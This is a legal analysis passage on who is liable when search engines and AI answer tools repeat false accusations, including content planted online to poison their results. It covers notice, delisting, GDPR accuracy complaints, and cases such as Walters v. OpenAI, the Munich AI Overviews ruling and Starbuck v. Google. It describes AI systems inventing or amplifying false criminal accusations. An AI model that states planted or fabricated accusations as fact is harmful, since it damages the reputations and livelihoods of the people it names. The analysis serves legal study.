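Notice plays a different legal role in England and Australia. Eady held that Google did not become a publisher while it was still trying to block the pages the training company had reported. In *Defteros*, Kiefel and Gleeson wrote that notice has no bearing on whether someone has published a statement. Notice can matter to the defence of innocent dissemination, which protects distributors such as newsagents who neither knew nor should have known they were passing on a libel. A search company that publishes a defamatory snippet could lose that defence after a complaint.

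The notice principle suits an index of links partly because of the scale of search. The trial judge in *Defteros* found that people made over 100 billion Google searches a month, and that 15% of searches were new. The search engine also could not judge whether a page was true or defamatory. A complaint gives the company information it lacks, and an exact web address identifies what to remove.

Stricter liability would also encourage search companies to remove too much. A website that hosts a post can ask its author to respond to a complaint, but a search company usually has no relationship with the author. The BGH expected that a search company at risk of liability would drop disputed pages, including lawful ones. Removing a link hides an entire article even when only one sentence is unlawful. DW's *Google wins German 'offensive links' case* (2018) quotes the court as saying that people could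 not make meaningful use of the internet without search engines.

But the principle gives planters an advantage. Google told the English court that it needed the address of each page and could not block the offending words without blocking a huge amount of other material. Someone who reposts an accusation on a new page can therefore force the victim to complain again. The accountant in case 1 also has to show that the accusation is clearly false. An official record showing no convictions would be strong evidence, but a vaguer accusation, such as cheating clients, would be much harder to disprove.

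### Removal under data protection law

In the EU, individuals can also use data protection law to ask a search company to remove results, without having to show that the company published anything or damaged their reputation. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognized this right in *Google Spain* in 2014. In 1998 a newspaper had printed two notices about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them.

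The court held that Google is itself responsible for how it uses personal data in search results. It may have to remove a page from searches for a person's name, even if the page is accurate and lawful, unless the public's interest in finding it is stronger. This removal, called delisting, leaves the page online, and other searches can still find it. By February 2018 Google had been asked to remove more than 2.4 million links and had agreed to about 43% of them, according to DW.

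The BGH noted in 2018 that people do not have to pursue the website first, because requiring this would make their protection less effective. This helps when the person who planted the falsehood is anonymous or abroad. However, data protection law protects only individuals, so the accountant could use it but not a large accounting firm.

In *TU and RE v. Google* (2022), two people in the investment business wanted Google to delist articles that criticised their companies and, they said, contained false claims. The website that published the articles had faced accusations of running negative stories about companies and then offering to remove them for money.

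The Court of Justice held that a person who asks for delisting must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and do not need a court judgment against the website. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself, but it must delist the page if the evidence is sufficient. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, Google can keep the page in its results until a court rules otherwise, but it must warn users about any legal proceedings over the page's accuracy once it learns of them.

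When the case returned to Germany in 2023, the BGH ordered Google to remove small preview photographs of the two people but not the articles, because the pair had not shown that the articles were manifestly inaccurate. The standard therefore works best against precise claims that a document can disprove, such as a claim about a prison sentence, and is less effective against someone who plants only insinuations.

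### Complaints about chatbots' accuracy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has relied on this duty in complaints against OpenAI, including one in April 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

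In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint, in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

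Neither complaint involved planted content, but both could affect people targeted by it. The Austrian regulator passed the 2024 complaint to its Irish counterpart, which supervises OpenAI's European business. In March 2025 the Irish regulator said it was still handling the complaint. A task force of European data protection authorities had already said in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors, a likely defence, is not enough to comply with the accuracy principle.

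Correcting a search index is fairly simple. The company removes the link between a name and a page, which doesn't change other results and is easy to reverse.

A trained model has no separate entry for the accountant that someone could delete. The developer can filter the model's output, but this may hide the falsehood without removing it, and a crude filter also blocks accurate information. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off answers that would have included certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom the chatbot had earlier falsely accused of sexual harassment. Such a filter also affects other people with the same name. The developer can instead train the model further, but must then test whether the accusation returns when someone words the question differently.

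Regulators also disagree about whether the law requires changes to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a stored language model contains no personal data, so people's rights apply only to the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model and on how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it. On Hamburg's view, the accountant could demand a correct answer but could not require changes to the model.

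### Does an AI answer resemble a search result?

Suppose the accountant in case 1 sues over an AI answer that says, "This accountant went to prison for fraud." The AI company will rely on the search cases and argue that it should have to act only after a complaint. Three of its arguments carry over from search, at least in part:

- **Scale.** People cannot check millions of answers before users see them. This excuses the company from human review, but not from automatic safeguards.
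- **Automation.** No employee chose the words. This would help under Eady's reasoning, but much less in Australia or Germany, where courts look at what the company's system does.
- **Third-party sources.** The accusation came from a forum, and the company has no records of its own about the accountant. It may really need a complaint to learn that the claim is false.

The comparison with search engines fails in other ways. In *Defteros*, it mattered that Google offered several results and that users chose what to open. Justice Gageler described a search result as an answer to the question of where information is. The prospective client in case 1 asked about the accountant, and the AI tool answered that question directly. Even if the answer includes links, a client who doesn't open them may never see the accountant's own website or notice that the accusation comes from one anonymous post.

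AI tools also differ from search engines because they rewrite what they find, and can produce a false accusation from accurate pages. In 2025 a Google AI summary wrongly named a Sydney newspaper illustrator as the alleged murderer of a child, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The illustrator's name had appeared in the credits of an article about the case. Complaining to the newspaper would not have helped, because the article was correct. In May 2026 a Munich court refused to treat Google's AI Overviews like ordinary search results, partly because of this problem, PPC Land reports.

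Autocomplete suggestions are a closer comparison than links, because the company's program composes them, as it does AI answers. But the comparison only partly helps the accountant, because the BGH required notice even for autocomplete. The accountant's best reply is that the BGH's reason for requiring notice is weaker here. The court thought advance checks could not catch every violation of personal rights and would make the feature unworkable. An AI tool already processes the text of its sources, so it could hold back criminal accusations that rest on one anonymous post without the company needing to know whether they are true.

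Notice would still be useful for claims that pass such checks, but it would have to work differently for AI tools than for search engines. A search company can remove the web address that a complaint identifies, but an AI tool may find the same accusation on another page or reword it the next day. A complaint about an AI answer should therefore identify the false claim as well as the page, and the company should test related questions before it treats the problem as solved. The BGH's autocomplete judgment is a precedent for this, since it requires a company to prevent similar violations after it receives a complaint.

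## When an AI answer counts as the company's own defamatory statement

Search companies have often avoided liability because courts saw them as pointing to other people's words. That defence fits AI answers less well because the company's own system words the accusation. Courts in the United States and Germany have begun to decide when the company is liable for such answers. Most of these cases concern accusations that the AI system apparently invented, so courts would have to adapt the reasoning to planted content.

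### The elements of defamation

Suppose an AI search tool tells the prospective client in case 1, "This accountant went to prison for fraud", and the accountant sues the AI company. The details vary between countries, but the claim depends on five elements:

1. Meaning: a reasonable reader would understand the answer as a factual claim that damages the accountant's reputation.
2. Publication: someone other than the accountant read it.
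3. Falsity: the accountant never went to prison. US claimants usually have to prove falsity if the subject is of public concern, while in England the company would have to prove that the accusation is true.
4. Fault: in the United States, the company was at least careless. English law does not require fault, although some distributors can defend themselves by showing that they took care.
5. Harm: the accountant's reputation suffered. English law requires serious harm, while US law sometimes presumes harm.

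AI companies have challenged several of these elements, and one dispute is about who is speaking. In a Georgia lawsuit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a tool for its users, so giving a user the text he had asked for was not publication. That argument makes some sense when a user asks for a draft and then decides whether to send it to anyone. But the client in case 1 only asked a question, and the accusation came from the AI tool.

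Another dispute is about who received the statement. Chatbots answer in private and may word the next answer differently, so people who discover an accusation by typing in their own name have not shown that anyone else saw it. The accountant can point to the client as a reader, but many victims would need the company's records to find one.

Companies also argue that reasonable readers do not take AI answers as fact, because the products carry warnings about mistakes. Since no employee wrote the answer, the two sides disagree about whose knowledge or carelessness counts as the company's fault.

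### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT answered that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation as its treasurer. Walters had never held that position, and the lawsuit did not accuse him of anything. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

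The court gave three independent reasons, according to Tedone (2026) in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when the foundation filed it. OpenAI also told users in its terms not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth, according to the think tank AEI. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

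The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which in US law means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court found no evidence of this, and the law firm Benesch points out that the court did not find even ordinary carelessness. Walters had argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew could make such mistakes. The court replied that accepting this argument would amount to imposing strict liability.

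Third, Walters had shown no harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

*Walters* is only a trial court ruling, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, though companies will cite it as proof that warnings protect them. Riehl received warnings about the specific answer, knew the subject and did not believe what he read. The client in case 1 knows nothing about the accountant's past, and the AI search tool would not warn the client that it could not open its source, because it has read the forum post. A general notice that AI can make mistakes gives the client much less reason for doubt than Riehl had.

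### The Munich judgment

German courts have been more willing to hold AI companies responsible. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court considered a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on a medical procedure. According to PPC Land, the court refused an injunction because the text as a whole was not false, but accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview. That case relied on competition law, but later that month a Hamburg court applied personality rights law, the German counterpart of defamation law, to a chatbot's false statement, as Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

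The most detailed ruling came from a Munich regional court on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies.

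LG München I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they answered the question in new words, arranged the claims under their own headings and advised readers what to do. Google had chosen to offer the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overviews connected the publishers to companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

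Google argued that it should have to act only after notice of an obvious violation, as Germany's highest civil court had held for search results. The Munich court disagreed because Google could check an overview, at least by comparing it with the pages it drew on. The court also reasoned that people need search results to find their way around the internet but can manage without AI summaries. It distinguished overviews from autocomplete, which only suggests questions and doesn't answer them.

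The court was also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers had no claim against the linked websites, which had never made the accusation. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a false statement that took some research to disprove could stay up with nobody responsible for it.

Google also argued, unsuccessfully, that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. German courts recognise that some people read only a newspaper's front page, so a headline that makes sense on its own can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The Munich court reasoned that an AI Overview is similarly complete in itself, and these overviews contained no sign that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

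Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. The court gave that protection less weight here because an algorithm had generated the opinions, so they did not express anyone's conviction. The publishers still lost on two points. One was the claim that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The court would not ban it because it did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it.

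The court issued a preliminary injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. An injunction in Germany does not require fault, so the court did not have to decide whether anyone at Google had been careless. The ruling is therefore hard to compare with *Walters*, where the claimant wanted compensation. An accountant who seeks compensation in Germany would also have to prove fault.

Google said its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). In June 2026 the company was set to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026), and there appears to be no decision on an appeal yet. Germany's highest civil court may first consider a related case from Hamm, where a court based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal.

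### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. He sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The case settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers from its AI products, including claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of the answers are true.

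On 24 July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, the judge has to accept the claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed. The ruling therefore decided very little about AI. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

The low standard mattered for publication. Starbuck relied on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constant falsehoods. The judge would not assume that all of the system's output was false, and noted that two people had also approached Starbuck about claims they had seen. Delaware law, unlike the Georgia court in *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

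As a public figure, Starbuck also has to prove actual malice. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before seeing evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this unusual attempt to use a chatbot's output as evidence against the company that made it. The alleged admission is weak evidence, because a system that can invent a criminal record could also have invented the admission. Starbuck's stronger argument is that he warned Google before the 22 answers appeared.

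Google wanted the judge to consider its warnings about AI mistakes. The judge declined because there was no evidence yet of what the warnings said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. The issue will come up again once both sides have exchanged evidence.

### Wolf River and MacIsaac

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company sued Google in March 2025 and claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone. It says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had published, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false.

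Google tried to move Wolf River's case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* calls Wolf River's claim considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of specific losses. The state court had apparently not ruled on the substance by 15 November 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026).

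The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also had evidence that someone believed an AI Overview. A First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after reading in it that he was a sex offender, and later apologised publicly (Narcity, *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*). He sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the lawsuit with a notice filed on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so the case produced no ruling.

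Both disputes make it harder to argue that reasonable people don't believe AI answers. If the allegations are accurate, a solar customer and a concert organiser made decisions because of such answers.

### Invented and planted accusations

In most of these disputes, the accusation reportedly appeared in no source.

| Dispute | Accusation | Was it in a source? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Embezzlement | No, the lawsuit did not contain it | OpenAI won |
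| Munich publishers and Google | Scams and links to dubious companies | The links were in no cited page; some complaints may have come from customer reviews | Injunction; Google set to appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assault and other crimes | Starbuck says the AI invented its sources | Continuing |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Wolf River says no cited page contained it | Continuing in state court |

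Case 1 is different because the forum post exists and contains the same accusation as the AI answer. The Munich reasoning relied partly on Google being able to find its error by comparing the overview with the linked pages. That part does not fit case 1, where the two would match because the planter supplied the page to support the false answer.

One part of the Munich judgment deals with a situation close to a planted accusation. Google showed the court negative reviews of the publishers from rating sites and forums. The court accepted that a few claims in the overview might have come from such reviews, for instance that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid.

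LG München I held Google responsible for these claims as well, because Google had adopted them by using the reviews to write new statements in words that no review contained. The claims were damaging enough that Google had to show they were true, and reviews by unknown users did not show this. Google also gave no evidence that it or its AI had checked them.

Nobody alleged that the reviews were fake, but the court's reasoning would apply equally if they were. An anonymous forum post is no better evidence of a prison sentence than an anonymous review is of a billing practice. The accountant could therefore rely on this part of the judgment even though the accusation has a source. The AI company's best reply would be that its tool quoted the post and named the forum, so it did not present the accusation as its own.

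### Repeating someone else's accusation

Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable as if they had made it first. The Restatement (Second) of Torts states this rule for the United States, and English courts have long followed a similar one. A newspaper that prints a rumour cannot defend itself by proving that the rumour existed. It would have to rely on the rumour's truth or on some other defence.

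Repeating an accusation spreads it to new people and can also make it more believable. Few people would reject an accountant because of one anonymous post on an obscure forum. The same claim looks more serious in a confident answer from a well-known company, especially if the reader assumes the system has compared several sources.

If a court applied the rule to case 1, the company could not escape liability by pointing to the forum post. It would still have several possible defences:

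- It could rely on innocent dissemination, the distributors' defence, which the Restatement also recognises. But a newsagent sells the newspaper unchanged, while the AI tool picks out one accusation and rewrites it.
- It could rely on the privilege for fair reports of official proceedings. This would protect an accurate summary of a court record, even if the allegations in it were false, but it does not cover a forum post.
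- It could argue that it relied on a reputable source. Some US courts protect newspapers that reprint a story from an established news agency without any reason to doubt it. This could help an AI company if the planter had managed to get the accusation into a respected newspaper.

In the United States the company would also argue that Section 230 blocks the claim, because someone else supplied the accusation.

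The Munich court's concern that victims would have nobody to sue is less persuasive here, because the accountant has a legal claim against the poster, while the publishers had none against the linked websites. Such a claim often fails in practice, and a court could decide that this leaves victims with too little protection, but that would extend the Munich argument. The republication rule gives the accountant a more direct argument, since it makes the repeater liable whether or not the victim can also sue the first speaker.

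### Fault when the target is a private person

US law makes it easier for private people than for public figures to win defamation cases. The leading case, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), resembles the accountant's. A magazine article falsely implied that Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, had a criminal record, and the magazine's editor made no effort to check. The US Supreme Court held that Gertz was not a public figure. States may let private people like him recover compensation for actual harm if the publisher was careless, but they may not hold a publisher liable without fault.

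The accountant is also a private person, and would argue that a careful company does not let its system accuse someone of a crime because of one anonymous post. The company would cite *Walters*, where the court refused to infer carelessness merely because the system could make mistakes. The accountant therefore has to identify a specific precaution that the company should have taken.

A planted accusation can make the company's fault easier to prove. No developer knows how to prevent every hallucination, but one that uses retrieval can give less weight to anonymous posts and look for a second source before repeating an accusation of crime. The accused accountant can ask why the company did neither. That argument is weaker if fifty convincing websites and a local newspaper all repeated the accusation, because even a careful company might have believed it.

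The accountant also has evidence of actual harm, because the client hired someone else. Walters had no such evidence, and under *Gertz* a private person generally must prove actual malice to recover presumed or punitive damages on a matter of public concern.

### Fault when the target is a public figure

Suppose the forum post accuses a senator instead of an accountant. The senator has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court explained that recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. The Court said a publisher's claim of good faith is unlikely to be convincing if the publisher made up the story or relied entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call.

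These examples closely resemble an AI system that invents an accusation and one that repeats an anonymous post. But the court had in mind a person who knows how weak the evidence is. At an AI company, usually nobody has read the post or the answer when a user sees it. As Adams notes, a claimant who sues an organisation must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and it is not yet clear who those people are when an AI system writes the text.

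The senator could argue that the company's managers knew their system repeated anonymous accusations and released it anyway. *Walters* weighs against this argument, because the court wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known the particular answer was probably false. If other courts agree, public figures will rarely win a lawsuit over the first appearance of a planted accusation. Their case is stronger once they have told the company about it.

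### How notice changes the result

The Munich publishers' complaint shows how notice can work in practice:

- 20 and 26 January 2026: the publishers found two overviews with the accusations.
- 2 February: their lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form.
- 10 February: a new search produced an overview that was similar in important respects.
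- 24 February: Google asked for more information.

LG München I did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. It decided only that, after a complaint, Google has to check for more than the obvious violations that matter for ordinary links. The court set no deadline, but eight days passed between the complaint and the third overview, and Google had not checked the text against its sources.

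By the April hearing, the search produced different overviews, with a warning not to confuse the business with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court still granted an injunction because Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the accusations, and the court could not rule out that Google's algorithms would produce them again. In Germany, a single corrected answer may therefore not be enough to avoid an injunction.

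In the United States, notice matters most for proving actual malice. Starbuck says he sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 answers appeared on 14 August. He had also complained publicly about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024. Adams used the letters to distinguish the case from *Walters*, where no one at OpenAI had reason to expect the false answer.

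But the judge had not seen the letters, and wrote only that they might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached people who could have stopped them. If the letters contained only general complaints about false statements, they would be much weaker evidence that Google knew a new accusation was false. Starbuck will have to prove what was in the letters, who read them and what those people could have done.

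A complaint gives a company less reason to doubt an accusation when the accusation comes from planted content. If the AI invented the claim, the company can search for a source and find none. If the accountant complains, the company will find the forum post, which seems to confirm the answer. US courts have also held that a publisher need not disbelieve its source just because the target denies the story, since people often deny true accusations. So the accountant should do more than deny the accusation, for example by sending an official certificate that shows no convictions and pointing out that the post is anonymous.

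Suppose the accountant sends this evidence on 1 March, and the tool repeats the accusation to another client on 20 March. For the first client's decision, the accountant can argue only that the company should have designed its system more carefully. By the time the tool answered the second client, the company had evidence that the accusation was false and had had time to act. If the employees responsible read the complaint and did nothing, even a public figure would have a realistic case.

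While the company checks the evidence, it can block the accusation in all answers about that person, whichever page the tool finds it on. This could temporarily block a true accusation, so the company could reasonably ask for some evidence with the complaint.

### Three ways to word the answer

The wording of the AI answer can change the result. The AI tool in case 1 might give any of these answers:

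1. "The accountant went to prison for fraud."
2. "A forum post says the accountant went to prison for fraud."
3. "An anonymous post claims that the accountant went to prison for fraud, but I found no court record or news report that supports it."

The first answer is the easiest to sue over. It presents the accusation as fact, and a link after the sentence does not change its meaning. The Munich court would probably treat the answer as the company's own statement, and under the republication rule the company could not defend itself by pointing to the forum post. A general warning at the bottom of the screen might help the company in a US court that read *Walters* broadly, but the client would not learn from it that this particular claim is doubtful.

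The second answer is literally true, because the post does say this, but naming the source does not normally defeat the republication rule. The company would still have to defend the accusation itself. Attribution does make it harder to argue that the company adopted the claim, which was important in Munich, and it gives the reader a reason to look at the source. That benefit is small if the answer says "a forum post" without mentioning that its author is unknown.

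Some US courts also recognise a "neutral reportage" privilege for accurate and impartial reports of serious accusations against public figures. The best-known decision, *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), concerned accusations by a prominent and responsible organisation. An anonymous forum user is not such an organisation, and the accountant is not a public figure. The privilege might help an AI tool that reports one senator's accusation against another during a public dispute.

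The third answer is much safer, though not completely safe. Courts consider statements in context, and the client learns both that the source is anonymous and that the tool found nothing to confirm the claim. But under the traditional republication rule, people can be liable for repeating a rumour even if they say they do not believe it, and the client may still avoid the accountant.

Where the doubt appears on the page also matters, and English and German law may differ on this. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors sued over a headline and photographs that seemed to show them in pornographic scenes. The article explained that someone had placed their faces on other people's bodies. The House of Lords rejected their claim because it assumed an ordinary reader would read the article as well as the headline. A German court might take account of readers who stop at the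 headline. An AI answer that opens with the accusation and hides the doubt behind a "show more" button would therefore be riskier in Germany.

The company also has to consider what the user asked. If the client asks whether the forum's accusation is true, the third answer is useful, because the client already knows about the accusation and needs help judging it. If the client asks only about the accountant's qualifications, the tool can give those and leave out the anonymous post, because repeating the accusation would introduce it to someone who had never heard it.

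## Platform immunity and free-speech limits

Even if the accountant in case 1 can prove every element of defamation, a US court may dismiss the claim under Section 230, which shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their answers. The EU's safe harbours are weaker than Section 230, and a company can lose them by ignoring a complaint. Lawmakers and judges developed most of these rules before AI systems wrote answers, so it is often unclear how they apply to planted content.

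### The text of Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. This gave online services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded the next year with Section 230. Its central sentence, in the U.S. Code (*47 USCS § 230*), forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". A company is therefore immune if it meets three conditions:

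1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. Search engines do, and AI chatbots probably do too.
2. Someone else provided the information.
3. The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that information.

The second condition is the difficult one for AI answers. An "information content provider" is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same statement, so a planter's contribution does not by itself make an AI company immune.

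The immunity covers many kinds of claims, including negligence, but has exceptions, such as federal criminal law and intellectual property. It never protects the person who wrote the false page.

Section 230 protects a platform even after it has been told that a post is false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received a stream of abusive calls and complained to AOL, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even after it knew the advertisements were fake. If Section 230 covers an AI answer, the company can ignore the accountant's proof that the accusation is false and still not be liable.

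### Material contribution

Courts often decide who "developed" unlawful content by asking who contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com required people looking for a room or a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose preferences about these matters. The court held that the website had no immunity for these questions or for the search system that used the answers, but was immune for a comments box where users could write whatever they wanted. The website eventually won the case because housing law did not apply to the choice of a flatmate.

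The court said that a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. An AI tool makes the same kind of change when it reads that the police questioned the accountant and answers that the accountant went to prison.

### The locksmith case

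The closest US precedent on planted content is the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (Garland, 2019). Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo over dishonest competitors who published hundreds or thousands of websites with false local addresses and phone numbers. People who are locked out usually want the nearest locksmith, so a false address can win business. The companies alleged that the search engines knowingly filled their results with these listings so that locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be noticed. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume the allegation was true.

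The court held that the search engines were immune for showing the fake websites, even if they knew the addresses were false. Immunity for their map pins was a harder question because the scammers had not drawn the pins. Garland, then the court's chief judge, compared a pin based on a false street address to a pin that shows where a user's phone is. In both cases, the search engine takes someone else's information and presents it in a different format.

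Some of the scammers' websites gave no street address, only a claim to serve the Washington area and a phone number with the local 202 area code. The search engines allegedly placed the pin at a more or less arbitrary spot in the area. The court held that the search engines were immune for these pins too, because the scammers' information limited where the pin could go and the algorithm was neutral, treating honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The locksmiths had alleged in their complaint that the scammers "tricked Google".

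An AI company whose system repeats a planted falsehood can make the same argument, but the decision has limits. Garland wrote in a footnote that Section 230 does not necessarily protect everything a company derives from other people's information. The court also rejected what it called the "remarkable suggestion" that search engines would be immune if they invented addresses themselves.

In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that Google was immune from liability for a search snippet that misled readers although its source did not. The snippet showed Colin O'Kroley's name next to the words "indecency with a child" because it ran together two entries in a legal publication, which had listed his unrelated lawsuit directly after a child-abuse case. The court reasoned that Google had only made automated editorial changes, such as removing spaces,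 and had not added to the text. An AI company could cite this decision when its system confuses two people, but an AI tool writes its own sentences, whereas Google's snippet contained only words from the source.

### Does Section 230 cover planted content in AI answers?

The argument for immunity starts from the statute's definitions. The providers it protects include those whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", according to Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), so Congress expected protected services to do more than copy. An AI company can add that the outsider who planted the falsehood invented it, and that its own system contributed only the wording.

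But that definition only identifies who counts as a provider, not who created a particular statement. A one-sentence digest of a forum post is still mostly the poster's information, but an answer that compares twenty pages, leaves out the doubts in some of them and reaches a conclusion contains a good deal that no page supplied. An AI tool's claim to immunity is strongest when it repeats a page faithfully, and weakens as it selects and combines more material and presents the result as fact.

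Several experts think Section 230 does not cover AI answers. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a member of Congress, holds this view. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer say the same of AI-generated content. Schneier (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, considers AI Overviews a much simpler question than social media feeds, where platforms choose which of their users' posts to promote.

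However, these experts mostly discuss hallucinations, and planted content is a harder case. In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, one of Robby Starbuck's lawyers expects AI companies to claim that their systems only "remix" existing text. The lawyer argues that this defense should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. The accountant cannot prove that, because the forum post came first.

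Immunity may also depend on how the claim reached the answer. Section 230 is a defence, so the company generally has to show that someone else provided the information. If its tool retrieved the forum post, the company can show this from its records. If the model learned the accusation in training, the developer may be unable to identify the page it came from, and a court would have more reason to conclude that the model made it up.

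### What courts have said about algorithms and AI

The US Supreme Court had a chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a lawsuit over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and would not be protected. His remark was not a ruling, and the court disposed of the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

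In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, read Section 230 narrowly. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who died after attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so the section did not protect it. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations as part of publishing other people's content. The decision is of limited help to the accountant because the court noted that TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's content if Nylah had searched for the video. People who use AI tools do ask for information, although they do not ask for a particular forum post.

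The ruling closest to AI answers concerned advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. The investors who sued had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and they alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's generative AI to produce some of the text and images. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a test in which a Reuters journalist requested an advertisement about earning 10% a week and the tool added a promise of steady weekly income to people tired of "living paycheck to paycheck". The judge reasoned that such language was Meta's creation even though a fraudster had inspired it.

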